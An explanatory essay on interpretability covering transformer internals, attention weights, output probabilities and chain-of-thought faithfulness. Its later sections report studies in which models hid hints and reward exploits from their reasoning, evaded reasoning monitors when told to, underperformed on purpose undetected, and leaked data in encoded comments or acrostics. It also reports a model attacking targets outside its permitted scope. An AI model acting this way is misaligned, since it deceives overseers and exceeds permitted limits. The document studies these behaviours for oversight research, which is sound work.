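# What current interpretability can and cannot show about what a language model is doing

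## The claim that everything is visible, and how a language model computes

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes a reply by repeating this computation. Software around the model uses the probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Developers specify a sequence of arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts these numbers until the predictions fit an enormous body of human writing, so no programmer writes the rules that lead from the text to the probabilities. Interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out what information the model represents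 on the way to its output, and which of its parts produce which behaviour.

Two slogans dominate public discussion of how much we can know about what a language model is doing. One is that nothing is hidden, since anyone with a copy of the model can inspect all of it. The other is that the model is a black box that nobody understands.

### What people have claimed

The claim that everything is visible is strongest as a claim about arithmetic. Someone with the input text, the architecture, every weight, the exact rounding rules and the random numbers for the sampling "could perform every operation with pen and paper", as Foreman wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, and would eventually reach Claude's output. Foreman guesses that a few billion clerks might produce one output in a couple of hundred years. The claim about arithmetic is correct. It also means that every number in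 the computation can be logged, because a computer can write to disk any number that a clerk could write on paper.

Others assume that knowing the arithmetic means understanding the model. The blog essay *LLMs are Not Impossible to Understand* (2025) objects to researchers calling the inner workings unknown: "We built these models. We understand the math that goes into them." The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went further, claiming in a 2023 briefing to the US President, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, that unspecified "recent advancements" had "resolved" the black-box problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, includes a response from Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He said that almost any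 machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Nanda was right, and the statement is still false three years later.

Another version of the claim is about the model's task. In *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, an Atlantic essay of June 2026, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compares a chatbot to the old game of repeatedly tapping the middle suggestion on a phone keyboard. A chatbot is "still a predictive-text game", he writes, except that nobody has to do the tapping. In *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026) also quotes Chiang as saying that conversations with these models are "cleverly disguised examples of sentence continuation" and that the machine "generates only one word at a time". Chiang is arguing about consciousness and moral agency, and he bases the comparison on what the program is for, not on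 what anyone has found inside one.

Some writers draw conclusions about what happens inside a language model. The Substack author shablag calls a large language model "a function approximator. Nothing more." In *When it Comes to AI*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that a deployed model "doesn't plot or plan or learn" because the same unchanging network produces every word, though he grants that the network encodes an impressive amount of understanding and knowledge. A commenter under the LessWrong post *The idea that ChatGPT is simply predicting the next word is …* argues that a hidden plan would need some state that the model carries from token to token without printing it. According to the commenter, GPT has no such state, so it "has nowhere to put the plan except for plain sight".

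The opposite claim, that no one fully understands these systems, is just as widespread. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that AI developers cannot always explain or predict their systems' behaviour, and that none of the AI companies dispute this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", which SignalFire's *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026) quotes alongside several similar statements. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a university event in November 2026 where the physicist Barak Shoshany showed a slide saying that AIs "are black boxes" that no one fully understands. A commenter under Hackaday's *Peering into the Black Box of Large Language Models* (2024) goes further, expecting that "because it did" will always be the final answer to why a model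 said something.

People who say that the black box is open sometimes have in mind pages like IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026), which says that "we actually can see inside" a language model. The same page says that halfway through the model's layers the box "remains its blackest", and that for most models researchers are far from knowing which layer does what. Knowing what is visible inside a model helps explain why these two statements are compatible.

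### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. *A Full Description of an LLM*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes step by step through one of them, Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion weights Meta released. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B has the same layout at about a fiftieth of the size, with 32 layers instead of 126 and vectors of 4,096 numbers instead of 16,384. Suppose this smaller model receives a text of 1,000 tokens, the last of which is the word "right".

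The model first looks up "right" in a table with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that were set by gradient descent and have no labels. In the larger 405B model, whose rows are longer, the row for "right" begins −0.00089, 0.0109, 0.00103. Soares read the first 32 entries aloud in two minutes and four seconds. He estimates that reciting the whole row would take more than seventeen hours and teach the reciter nothing about what the word means to Llama.

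The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds two outputs, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block. The final vector is the sum of the embedding and 64 of these outputs, all in the same 4,096 dimensions.

The attention block is the only place where information moves between positions. It contains 32 attention heads working side by side. For the token "right", each head computes a query, a list of 128 numbers, from the residual stream. Every position up to and including this one supplies a key and a value, also 128 numbers each. (Groups of four heads share their keys and values, so a layer has eight sets of those and not 32.) The head multiplies the query with a key entry by entry and adds up the products, and a larger sum means a better match. A function called softmax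 turns the sums into fractions between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. These are the attention weights. The head then averages the values in those proportions:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √128) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √128), and the head's output is Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

where *q* is the query, and *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the key and value at position *j*.

*If Anyone Builds It* works through a small example by hand, using powers of two in place of the exponential. The query is (−1, 1, −2). Position A has the key (1, 2, −1), which gives a match score of 3, and position B has the key (−2, 1, 1), which gives a score of 1. Raising two to those powers gives 8 and 2, so the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If A's value is (0, 3, 1, 2) and B's is (2, −2, 0, 1), the head outputs (0.4, 2.0, 0.8, 1.8). In a real model, a head like this might pick up nearby words about directions or beliefs, which would help distinguish a right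 turn from a right answer. Another matrix then combines the outputs of all 32 heads, and the result is added to the residual stream.

The feed-forward block comes next and handles each position separately. It expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 4,096. The units in the middle are the layer's neurons. About 70 per cent of the 8B model's weights are in these blocks. Researchers tried many nonlinear functions, and SwiGLU, the one Llama uses, was adopted because it worked well. People who say "we understand the math" are right that the formula fits on one line, but the paper that introduced SwiGLU gives no reason why it beats the alternatives and attributes the success of such designs to "divine benevolence".

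After 32 layers, the model multiplies the final state of the residual stream by one last matrix, which yields a raw score, or logit, for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into the output probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, such as "at" or "answer", and adds it to the text, which is now 1,001 tokens long.

### What a log of the visible parts would hold

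People usually offer the tokens, attention weights and output probabilities as proof of transparency. The tally below is for Llama 3.1 8B at the single position of "right", with 1,000 tokens of context. An activation here is any number the model computes while processing this text, unlike the model's weights, which are the same for every text.

| Numbers computed at one position | Count | In a log of tokens, attention weights and probabilities? |
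|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (32 layers × 32 heads × 1,000 positions) | 1,024,000 | Yes |
| Output probabilities | 128,256 | Yes |
| Queries, keys and values | 196,608 | No |
| Value mixtures that the heads produce | 131,072 | No |
| Attention blocks' additions to the residual stream | 131,072 | No |
| Neuron activations in the feed-forward blocks | 458,752 | No |
| Feed-forward blocks' additions to the residual stream | 131,072 | No |
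| States of the residual stream (embedding, then after each addition) | 266,240 | No |

That is 2,467,072 numbers, and the log would hold 1,152,256 of them, or 47 per cent. The total would roughly double if it included smaller intermediate steps, such as the raw match scores and the two values that SwiGLU multiplies to make each neuron's activation.

The percentage is a poor guide to how much the log reveals, though, because it depends mostly on the length of the text. The number of attention weights grows with context, and nothing else in the table does. With 100 tokens of context the log would hold 15 per cent of the numbers, and with 10,000 it would hold 89 per cent, but it would reveal no more about what happened in the feed-forward blocks. The kind of number that is missing matters more. Attention weights are mixing proportions, which show that a head drew four-fifths of its input from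 position A, but not what was at position A. Swapping the two values in the miniature example leaves the attention weights at 0.8 and 0.2 but changes the head's output from (0.4, 2.0, 0.8, 1.8) to (1.6, −1.0, 0.2, 1.2). For our one position in Llama 3.1 8B, the million attention weights are proportions for mixing about 33 million value numbers, nearly all of them computed at earlier positions. The log contains none of these value numbers and none of the feed-forward activations.

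Anyone with the weights can still recover the rest by rerunning the model on the same tokens and saving every row of the table, which takes about five megabytes for this position. As Henry points out, people who use a commercial model through its interface cannot do this. They only send text and get text back, so the model is a black box to them. The company imposes this limit on their access but is not subject to it.

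The table also bears on the LessWrong commenter's argument that a plan has nowhere to hide. Each token position produces 65,536 numbers, its keys and values across all layers, which serving software normally keeps in memory and every later position uses. So the model does carry forward a large state that is not printed. The commenter can still reply that this state adds nothing to the text, because it is a function of the text and the weights and could be deleted and recomputed from the transcript. Someone who runs the whole model can indeed recompute it, but that does not put it "in plain sight", because a reader of the transcript sees neither the numbers nor what they represent. The same comment's comparison with AlphaGo has this weakness too, since a board position determines what a deterministic program will do next but does not show the search it will use to choose its move.

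### Access and understanding

Both slogans rest on a confusion between having the numbers and understanding what they mean. Henry objects that Shoshany's slide merges the claim that we cannot look inside a model with the claim that we do not yet fully understand what we see there. The first claim is false for anyone who has the weights, but the second is true. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* also reads Amodei's remark narrowly, as a statement about the inner workings of connected neurons rather than about AI systems in general, about which much is well known.

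The essay *LLMs are Not Impossible to Understand* argues against this distinction with an analogy. A programmer who writes in C does not know which machine instructions the compiler will produce, but nobody concludes that the programmer "doesn't know" what the program does, so understanding a language model should not require knowing every weight. The analogy fails because the C programmer wrote a higher-level description, and the compiler derived the instructions from it. A language model's weights were not derived from such a description, and interpretability research is the search for one. People write the training code, but it does not supply that description. As segyges observes in *Do we understand how neural networks*, nobody can determine what poem the finished network will write by reading the training code, so the way to find out is to ask it for one.

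The same essay describes a language model as a Markov chain, a table of which words follow which, with a neural network in place of the table. For the text "See Spot. See Spot run. Run Spot run." the table has four rows and anyone can read it. The description also fits Llama if each row stands for one possible context. But with a vocabulary of 128,256 and contexts of 1,000 tokens, the table would have about 10⁵¹⁰⁸ rows. No such table exists. Instead, the network computes each row when it is needed, including for texts that nobody has written before. Calling the model a prediction table doesn't explain how the network does this.

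Carrying out the computation doesn't make it understandable either. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, a fast human would need more than ten million years to write down every calculation the 405B model uses to get from 1,000 tokens to the next one, and would end up "no wiser than before" about what the model had been thinking. Foreman's clerks are in the same position. This argument shows that executing the steps is not enough to understand them, but it leaves open whether somebody could learn a great deal by studying the clerks' paperwork, which is what interpretability researchers hope to do. Henry notes that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why.

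Nobody can check explanations of the worm against a known answer, but Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) studied a system where this is possible in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and early game consoles, that reproduces its 3,510 transistors. They could record every transistor at every moment without noise, and rerun the chip as often as they liked. The behaviours they studied were the chip starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They analysed the recordings the way neuroscientists analyse recordings from a brain, and compared the results with what engineers already know about how the chip works.

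In one experiment Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time. For 1,565 of them the removal changed nothing, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred mattered for some games and not for others. These transistors implement small general operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need during the test and another did not, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the pixel last drawn on the screen, but this correlation, though real, did not explain how the chip works. A method for compressing all the recordings into a few patterns picked up the chip's clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, which they could recognise because they knew in advance that such signals existed. The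 methods all found real structure in the data, but they did not recover the registers, adders and instruction decoding that an engineer would use to explain the chip.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a complete recording brings understanding, but weaker evidence about language models. The methods came from neuroscience, where some were designed for sparse and noisy data, and interpretability researchers have since developed others for networks that they can alter at will. People do understand the 6502, so the fault lay with the methods. But the chip's designer built it out of separate modules for the convenience of other designers, and a trained network lacks this aid to understanding. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers have found language models following different procedures for variations of the same task, in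 ways that seem arbitrary. It also reports that many independent clusters of components in one model can all do the same thing, which makes it hard to tell what any single cluster contributes. A neuron or a residual-stream slot also need not correspond to one concept, since a network may pack more features (properties of the text or task that it represents) into a vector than the vector has slots.

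### Faithful and plausible explanations

IBM's writer describes what happens inside GPT-3 when someone asks it, "Should I eat this hot dog?" The first layer uses the words "I" and "eat" to update "dog" to "dog"-the-object. Later layers update it to a kind of food, then to a food in a casual question from a user. The account is easy to follow and consistent with what researchers broadly believe about how layers divide the work, but the writer concedes that it is at best "based on a true story", and nobody recorded GPT-3 taking these steps in this order.

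Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the process by which the model actually reached its output. A convincing explanation can describe a computation that never took place, and an accurate one, such as a page of matrix products, can fail to convince anyone. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people whether an explanation seems right measures plausibility and so cannot test faithfulness, a point that much of the earlier literature had ignored. They also doubt that it is sensible to demand perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simpler than the model will leave something out, and they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

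The hot-dog story could be fairly faithful. Testing it would require looking at the activations layer by layer and then changing them. Until someone does that for this model and this sentence, the story's readability is no evidence that it is true. Readability is no evidence for the Donkey Kong transistor story either, although that story was based on an experiment.

### Present, used, absent

Claims about a model's internals come in three grades, and they need different evidence.

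The weakest claim is that a feature is present. For the word "right", this would mean that someone can tell from the activations at the word's position whether it refers to a direction. One successful demonstration is enough to establish this, but it establishes little else, because the information can be a by-product of the network's computation, just as some transistors in the 6502 tracked pixel brightness.

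The stronger claim that the model uses the feature needs causal evidence. Researchers can alter only the part of the activations that marks "right" as a direction and see whether the probability moves from "at the lights" towards "answer". Even a sound causal finding can be misinterpreted. Removing a transistor from the chip did stop Donkey Kong, but the description of the transistor's job was wrong.

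The claim that a feature is absent is the hardest to establish because it covers every place in the network where the feature might be and every form it might take, so a search that finds nothing isn't enough. Several of the public statements are claims of this kind, based on a description of the machine without any search. One is that a model approximates a function and does "nothing more." A model does approximate a function, but that doesn't rule out any account of how. As Shevlin argues against Chiang, almost anything can be described at several levels, and a baby is at once a mass of fermions and bosons, a conglomeration of cells and the child of Mr and Mrs Jones. "One word at a time" has a similar problem. 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* distinguishes putting out one word at a time, which both models and people do, from thinking about only one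 word at a time, which is a claim about the computation in between. IBM's writer says that learning of one experiment broke the habit of thinking about models this way. Anthropic's researchers had expected Claude to improvise until it reached the end of a rhyming line, but they found internal patterns for the rhyme word "rabbit" already active while the model was working on the line's first few words.

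A language model's architecture can show, without any experiment, that the model does not do certain things. In a transformer like Llama, no activation at position 500 depends on the token at position 501, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Likewise, if the weights do not change after deployment, as Newport's premise states, the model does not learn by changing them. But fixed weights do not rule out planning, since a chess program looks several moves ahead even though its code is also fixed.

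## What output tokens, probabilities and written reasoning show

Users of a commercial language model get its text, sometimes the probabilities it assigned to tokens, and with most recent models some form of the reasoning it writes before answering. The probabilities and the reasoning can both seem to show how the model reached its answer.

### From scores to probabilities

For the word "right", Llama's last matrix produced 128,256 logits, which softmax converts into probabilities:

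*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator can change without touching the network. If there were only three tokens, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, the first would have a probability of 0.71 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.55 at 2. Only the differences between logits matter. Logits of 103, 102 and 100 give exactly the same probabilities as 3, 2 and 0, so nobody can recover even the network's final scores from its output distribution.

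Gradient descent first set the model's weights to give high probabilities to the tokens that came next in human writing. Later training pushed the model towards replies that people or automatic graders preferred. An output probability is therefore a score for one continuation of a given text, and it may differ from the model's confidence that a statement is true. For example, any good model should give "cheese" a high probability after "In the story, the moon was made of", whatever it represents about the moon.

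A second problem is that a model can split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Suppose someone asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, and a model gives 0.40 to "Jane Austen", 0.35 to "George Eliot" and 0.25 to "Mary Ann Evans", which was Eliot's real name. The most probable answer is wrong, even though the model gives the right woman 0.60 in total. Ari Holtzman and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, and found that correcting for it raised models' scores on many multiple-choice tests. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, sampled several answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and measured how widely probability was spread across the groups. That spread predicted wrong answers better than the spread across exact wordings.

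### What the probabilities predict

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability of the token "True". That probability was a reasonable guide to whether the answer was correct, although it is still only the probability that the model continues the text with "True".

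Later training can worsen a model's calibration. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between probability and accuracy on a set of exam questions was 0.007 for the model trained only to predict text. After OpenAI trained it further to be a helpful assistant, the gap was 0.074, about ten times as large.

In *Out of the (Black)Box*, the finance researchers Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2025) make a much more ambitious case for reading probabilities. They argue that a chatbot's text comes from two black boxes, the transformer and the decoding strategy, which is the often undisclosed set of rules that software uses to pick tokens from the transformer's distribution. Looking at the distribution directly bypasses the decoding strategy and, in their view, gives a record of the transformer's "inner beliefs".

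To test this, they gave GPT-4 10,000 company news items and asked whether each was positive or negative. They defined inner confidence as how far the model's probabilities were from an even split, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the direction of the company's share price that day. In the tenth of cases with the highest inner confidence, GPT-4 was right about 72.5 per cent of the time, while in the lower tenths it was right less than half the time. Share prices are a harsh standard because a price can fall for other reasons even when the model reads the news correctly, so this is a real success for the method. It shows that the probabilities are useful for ranking GPT-4's answers by how likely they are to be correct. Calibration is a stronger property because it also requires the probabilities to equal the success rates.

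The researchers then compared these probabilities with declared confidence, the number the model writes when asked how sure it is. GPT-4 wrote exactly 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 in 85 per cent of cases, and GPT-3.5 wrote exactly 0.8 in 77 per cent. Reversing the scale, so that 0 meant certain and 1 meant unsure, disrupted the declared numbers but had little effect on the probabilities. For the same news item, GPT-4 also declared more confidence when the software had happened to draw the answer "positive", so declared confidence cannot simply be a report of how sure the model was before the draw.

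Declared confidence is a poor measure of whether a language model is right, but in Chen and colleagues' study it contained some information that the output probabilities did not. When they used both measures together to predict whether GPT-4 was right, each remained statistically significant. Their conclusion that language models "cannot assess their own confidence" therefore overstates their result.

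### Why the same probabilities can come from different processes

*Out of the (Black)Box* claims that output probabilities reveal the internal mechanics of a model's decisions. It compares inner confidence to "a brain scan" and supports the comparison with several experiments. Asked for a random digit, the model favoured 7. In a game where the rational strategy was to write "A" half the time regardless of what had happened before, the model's probabilities strongly favoured "A" and shifted with the history of the game. When the model received news articles one fragment at a time, its inner confidence rose as it received more of each article. It changed its answer least often on the articles where its final confidence was high.

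These are good experiments on behaviour, and they show much more than a sampled answer would have. But in each, the researchers changed the prompt and recorded the output distribution, and did not observe the model's computation in between. In the news test, "A" stood for a positive item, so part of the model's apparent belief about the news could be a preference for the letter. Swapping the labels would help to separate the two.

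No set of output probabilities can show by itself which method produced an answer. For example, two programs could add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. One looks up the sum in a table with an entry for each of the 10,000 pairs, while the other adds column by column and carries the one. If both programs give the correct sum a logit of 10 and every other answer a logit of 0, their output probabilities are identical for every pair.

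They are still different programs, but finding this out requires looking inside them. Only the adding procedure computes a carry. Deleting one entry from the table makes one sum wrong. Disabling the carry from the units column in the adding procedure makes 4,500 sums wrong, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to ten or more.

Testing a model on larger numbers can show that it isn't just looking up answers in a stored table of sums. A table with no entry for 100 + 7 would fail on that question, and a table extended to include it would fail on another. A table for all sums of two ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries, far more than the weights of any existing model could store separately, so a model that adds such numbers reliably must use a more economical method. Outputs can therefore rule out some internal processes, especially when combined with a limit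 on the model's size, but they don't show which of the many remaining methods the model uses. Asking the model doesn't reliably show this either. When Anthropic's researchers traced how an earlier Claude model adds, its actual method did not match the schoolbook one it described.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that seems to describe how a model reaches its answer. The model writes it before the answer, unlike an explanation requested afterwards, so every later token can draw on it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), so a calculation with more dependent steps than those layers can carry out has to pass through the text, where each new token starts another run through the network. Developers also train recent models to reason at length before they answer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good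 results. The written steps can therefore be part of the computation that produces the answer. But the model may not use every step it writes, and it may rely on information it leaves out.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions a known influence on their answers. In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. On 13 reasoning tasks, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 per cent as the models moved towards the answer the prompt favoured, and their written reasoning defended the wrong answers on other grounds. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the influence.

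Those models had no special training in reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models with such training in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it did not mention the hint and 1,439 when it did, so it wasn't leaving hints out to save space.

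In another part of the study, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn a reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Comparing a model's answers with and without a hint is a proper experiment, and it shows that something can influence an answer without appearing in the written reasoning. This rules out the common inference that a factor played no part because the model never mentioned it. The experiment shows little about how the hint influenced the answer, because that happened in the activations.

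But these experiments test written reasoning where the model needs it least, because a model can easily use a hint that simply names an answer without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models had to work through a hint in writing to benefit from it, their reasoning nearly always showed that they had used it. Written reasoning can omit a lot and still reveal a plan that was too complicated for the model to carry out without it.

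### How well a monitor can read GPT-6 Astra

Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a reader can work out from a model's reasoning what the model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the monitorability of Astra, released in September 2026, and compares it with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, a second model, the monitor, has to answer a question about how Astra carried out a task. In the main comparison, the monitor was Sol, which saw either the reasoning alone, the actions and final answers alone, or everything.

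Some of these tests build directly on the hint experiments. Researchers change something in the prompt, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In other tests, the monitor has to determine which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model cheated on a coding task that had no honest solution. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor cannot do well by flagging everything.

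Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, Anthropic found that the uninformative reasoning was longer. In several tests, the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length. But anyone monitoring Astra has to work with the shorter reasoning it actually produces, and with both models at the medium effort setting, Astra scored lower on almost every test.

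The length of the reasoning did not explain everything. In a test on health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning, even when long, gave what looked like an independent rationale. Turpin and colleagues had seen the same pattern three years earlier. Astra's final answers in the health test did cite the change more often than Sol's, so some of the evidence appeared in the reply instead of the reasoning. In the coding tasks, Astra was also more ambiguous than Sol about cheating. It often described a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more explicitly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, and a habit of describing things in flattering terms could produce the same words.

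A higher monitoring score doesn't always mean that a model is more honest. Monitors given only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it leaked in one test. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually used encoded comments that were easy to spot.

### Control over the reasoning, and answers without it

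A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of what the model is doing if the model can control how it writes that reasoning. To test this, OpenAI gave models questions along with instructions for the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own version of the test and also measured how hard a mathematics problem the models could solve without written reasoning.

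| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI; passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths problems solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor of the reasoning, when the model had instructions to evade it | nearly 100% | under 11% |

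In two of the system card's examples, Astra controlled its written reasoning as instructed, but only one of the texts contains work on the question. In the first, Astra was told to alternate capital and small letters, and it worked through a physics problem in that style. The text looks odd but contains a correct calculation. In the second, Astra had to identify an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without reasoning about the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, a mug and dust in the air, and then gave the right answer. The text does not include the steps Astra used to retrieve the name.

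The minutes in the table measure a problem's difficulty by how long people take to solve it, not how long the model takes. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be inflated if similar problems were in its training data. A separate paper, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, also reports gains over the older GPT-5.5. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the paper's 37 benchmarks for quick answers, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Scores this close to the maximum make a precise estimate hard. The gains were clearest on tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as looking up one item to find the next.

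When a model solves such a problem in a single pass through its layers, the intermediate steps exist only as activations, so a transcript cannot contain them. Researchers have begun to look for unspoken content in these activations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's readings of internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2.

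Written reasoning is better evidence that a model considered something than that it didn't. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote of being under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high effort setting. The true rate of recognition could be higher, since Astra could have recognised the evaluation in other samples without writing so. Written reasoning also may not determine what the model does. In a subset of risky runs from AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra's reasoning always considered the permitted scope, but Astra still often attacked targets outside it.

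Outsiders often can't read a model's raw reasoning. Companies may show users a summary instead, and when AISI tested Astra through the ordinary interface, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing on long cybersecurity tasks. The raw reasoning that AISI did read was compressed but generally understandable, with more unclear phrases than before.

### Hiding, and what a model cannot yet hide

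OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that its findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. This caveat applies to the sabotage and evasion results, but it doesn't explain the lower scores on the ordinary tests, where nobody asked Astra to hide anything.

Researchers told Astra to attack a decoy computer system and measured how often a monitor reading its written reasoning noticed. When the instructions didn't mention a monitor, the monitor caught every successful attack. When the instructions added only that a monitor was reading the reasoning, Astra wrote much less of it, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. At the highest effort settings, some successful attacks came with no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack, because breaking into a system leaves obvious traces.

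Deliberate underperformance leaves hardly any evidence in a model's answers, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it. On a test of dangerous knowledge, instructions to do badly lowered both models' accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. The last row of the table gives the share of the resulting wrong answers that a specialised monitor caught when the models were also told to avoid detection. Part of OpenAI's deployed monitoring system, which reads actions as well as reasoning, caught almost none of them for either model.

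The result was different for mathematics. OpenAI selected problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, then told it to solve them secretly during an unrelated programming job and hide the numerical answers in its code. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to everything detected the extra work every time. Sol, given the same assignment, failed almost completely on some problems that it could normally solve. Neither model could disguise a long calculation as innocent text. This strongly supports METR's point that reasoning a task requires still shows up in writing, even when the model has been told to hide it.

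The protection this gives depends on how many tasks require written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, in step with its ability to work without written reasoning. The company is fairly confident that it did not cause this by directly rewarding or penalising the reasoning text, and is still looking for the cause. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes with alarm. The mathematics test covers only problems that Astra cannot yet do without written reasoning, and AISI's estimate of what Astra can do without it is more than eight times the figure for Sol.

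## What attention weights show

Attention weights often don't show which words determined a model's output. Anyone who runs an open model can record these weights, and software often draws them as a heatmap, with darker colours for words that get more attention. Many papers of the 2010s treated such heatmaps as explanations. For example, if a model called a film review negative and most of its attention was on the word "waste", that word was taken to be the reason. Researchers began to test this interpretation in 2019.

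### Large weights and small contributions

An attention head's output *o* is the sum of the values *v*ⱼ at the positions it can see, each multiplied by its attention weight *a*ⱼ:

*o* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

Position *j* adds *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ to the output, but a heatmap shows only *a*ⱼ.

Suppose a head attends to two positions. Position A has a weight of 0.9 and the value vector (0.1, 0), so it adds (0.09, 0) to the head's output. Position B has a weight of 0.1 and the value vector (0, 5), so it adds (0, 0.5). B contributes more than five times as much as A with a ninth of the weight, but on a heatmap of the weights A would be dark and B almost blank.

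The direction of a value matters as well as its length. If A's value were (0, −0.1), it would point the opposite way from B's, and A would subtract 0.09 from the 0.5 that B adds. A heatmap cannot show this, because attention weights are never negative.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine weight, length and direction in one number:

*c*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ × (‖*v*ⱼ‖ / ‖*o*‖) × cos(*o*, *v*ⱼ)

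They measure each value after the head's output matrix has transformed it, because it reaches the residual stream in that form. The contributions within a head add up to 100 per cent. In the example with values at right angles, A contributes 3 per cent and B 97 per cent. When the values point in opposite directions, A contributes −22 per cent and B 122 per cent.

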